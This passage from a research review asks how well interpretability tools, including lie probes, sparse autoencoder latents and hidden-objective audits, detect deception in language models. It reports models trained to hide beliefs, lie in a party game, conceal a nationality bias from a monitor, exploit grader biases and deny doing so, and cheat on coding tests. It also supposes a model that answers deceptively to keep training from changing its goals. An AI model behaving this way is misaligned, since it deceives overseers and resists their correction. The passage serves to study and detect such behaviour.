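Cooney and colleagues tested lies that came from training rather than from a prompt. They trained 13 versions of two Qwen models to hide a belief or behaviour, such as assuming that the user is female, and kept only lies where the model's written reasoning showed the relevant belief. A probe like Goldowsky-Dill's had a median balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest answers) of 0.85 on prompted lies and 0.52 on trained ones.

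The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe could still partly rank the answers, but the threshold set on ordinary responses no longer separated them. The probe also did no better than chance when the researchers prompted an ordinary model to keep the same secret about gender, so training was not the only cause of the failure. A language model that read the written reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but this test favoured it because the researchers had used the same reasoning to select the lies. The researchers did not train any model to evade the detectors, and such training might make detection harder still.

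The best evidence for deception probes comes from *Telling FIBS*, in which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts from 28 groups of examples, including deception games, pressure to lie and false answers to follow-up questions. In most of these transcripts, a reader could identify a false statement from what came earlier. The researchers also built more complex probes that combine many tokens and several layers.

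They then compared two models that both denied having the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was telling the truth, but their transcripts had the same structure once the written reasoning was removed. The probe separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. At its usual threshold, it flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Although the probe was trained mainly on lies that a reader could check, it worked on these lies, which no reader could detect from the transcript.

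Part of the improvement came from better data. The researchers found that adding training examples made it easier to detect hidden tasks that AI agents were carrying out. But variety alone isn't always enough. When Cooney and colleagues trained their simpler probe on more varied instructions, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81.

Hollinsworth and colleagues' probe also targets statements that the model believes are false, not an intention to deceive, so it could miss a model that misleads someone with carefully chosen true statements. Researchers had deliberately given the models with hidden goals those goals, so the result may not extend to a goal that arises unintentionally during training.

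### Latents labelled "deception"

Some sparse autoencoders already contain latents with labels such as "deception and betrayal". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether these latents respond when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which one player secretly leads the opposing side. The model received a transcript of earlier rounds that made it the secret leader, and the other players then asked which side it was on. It would probably lose if it told the truth but might win if it lied. All 38 models in the main version of the game lied at least once.

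The latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive during most of the lies the researchers examined. Only one related latent, for secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. Llama 3.3 70B also kept lying whether the researchers raised or lowered the activity of more than 100 latents with labels related to deception, although the same method could stop it from mentioning bananas.

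A latent labelled "deception and betrayal" might respond only to stories about betrayal, as a neuron might respond to the word "pain" without being involved in feeling pain. If such a latent is inactive, that is weak evidence about whether the model represents its own lie. The steering result is also hard to interpret, because a feature can indicate a behaviour without controlling it. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) reports that detecting deception and controlling it do not always go together.

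DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success when they ignored the labels. In an insider-trading scenario, the overall pattern of latent activity separated responses that made the illegal trade from those that refused. But some of the latents with the largest differences were related to financial transactions and code for executing trades, so they may have distinguished trading from not trading, whether or not anyone was deceived.

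The researchers describe their findings as preliminary, and they ran as few as two trials on some models. The results are still a good reason not to treat an inactive "deception" latent as evidence of honesty.

### Does a deceptive model need a deception feature?

A deception probe can work only if something in the activations differs between deceptive and honest answers. The way a model chooses its answers might not create such a difference. Developers often train models on scores from a grader, which can be a person or another model. Suppose a model learns to predict these scores and gives the answer it predicts will score highest. If the grader can check the facts, that answer will usually be true. If the grader can't, it may be false but convincing. The model uses the same procedure in both cases, and that procedure is better described as predicting what the grader will accept than as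 deception.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda discuss a similar experiment in which researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications. The training rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities but penalized summaries that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically, which concealed the bias from the monitor. It may have planned this concealment, but a habit of writing harsher summaries for some nationalities would have had the same effect. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda expect simple forms of deception like this to have separate mechanisms, with no single feature active in all of them.

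People can easily name a feature for what a grader will accept, so it would not be alien, but it would be unlabelled if the only labels were "honest" and "deceptive". To train a probe for it, researchers would need true answers that the grader rejects and false answers that it accepts. Without such examples, a probe for truth could also learn what the grader will accept. *How well do truth probes generalise?* similarly warns that training on human labels encourages a probe to predict what people would call correct rather than what the model believes.

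But a model that chooses answers by their expected score may still represent whether they are true. Models learn to predict a vast amount of human writing, which includes many lies, suspicions and confessions. What a character says next often depends on whether the character is lying, so a capable model probably represents lying in some form. A probe can find that representation without a complete list of the model's concepts, as long as its examples separate lying from the properties that usually accompany it. If no single feature is enough, the probe can combine many.

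Tests of transfer support this argument to some extent. In *How well do truth probes generalise?*, probes for true statements in Llama 2 13B often worked on other subjects. Of the probes on middle and later layers, 36% were more than 80% as accurate as probes trained directly on the new datasets. Hollinsworth and colleagues' result with hidden goals is stronger evidence, because it involves lies about the model itself. Human writing can't guarantee that a model uses the same representation when it misleads someone as when it reads about a liar.

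### What have broader searches found?

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a model's unknown objective. They trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, and to refuse to admit this. Reward models are the automated graders developers use in training, so the planted objective was nearly the same as tracking what a grader will accept.

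Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and three found it. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only converse with the model. The teams didn't need a label for the objective in advance, but they knew there was something to find. The training data also contained useful clues, because the researchers had instilled the objective partly with documents about the graders' biases. In a real case, the training data might not contain such documents.

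Asking a model about its objectives can be misleading. Cooney and colleagues put 22 yes-or-no questions to an ordinary Llama 3.3 70B and to a Llama model that other researchers had trained to have a similar hidden objective. The ordinary model falsely confessed to four things, including having a hidden objective. The trained model correctly said it had one, but denied having been trained to exploit the graders' biases and falsely claimed it secretly wanted to take over the world.

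In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained GPT-4o on bad advice about a narrow subject, such as car maintenance, and found that it also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. When asked for quick ways to make money, one version suggested robbing a bank. "Bad car advice" would have been too narrow a label for what the model had learned, because the training also changed its answers on other subjects.

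To find a better one, they compared activations before and after this training using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents. They ranked the latents by how much their average activity increased on 44 test prompts, then changed the activity of each of the top 1,000 to see whether this made the original model misbehave. The latent with the strongest effect responded to toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Increasing its activity made an ordinary model misbehave, and reducing it made the badly trained models behave better. Several of the other most influential latents concerned sarcasm. Searching the labels for "deception" would not have found the toxic persona and sarcasm latents.

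The latent could also give an early warning. Its activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored 0% on the standard misbehaviour test. It was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems but scored 0% on the same test.

This search depended on known misbehaviour, even though it did not start with a label. Wang and colleagues used prompts that revealed the misbehaviour to rank the latents and test their effects. When they ranked the latents using only the training data, the toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still among the top 100. An investigator who read those 100 might have recognized the problem without seeing the model misbehave. The researchers did not find a way to test which latents mattered without knowing what behaviour to measure, and they note that longer and more varied training would probably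 make the comparison harder.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models, including some related to deception and manipulation. When they searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that affected behaviour, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that models learn such concepts from human writing, and suggests that investigators may have more success looking for a type of character than for individual lies.

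Even a probe that reliably detected lies would not show why the model lied. Suppose a model in training gives the answer that the grader expects instead of the one it believes is right, because it reasons that this will keep training from changing its goals. A deception probe might flag the answer as something the model believes to be false, but investigators would need a separate test to find out that the model was protecting its goals.
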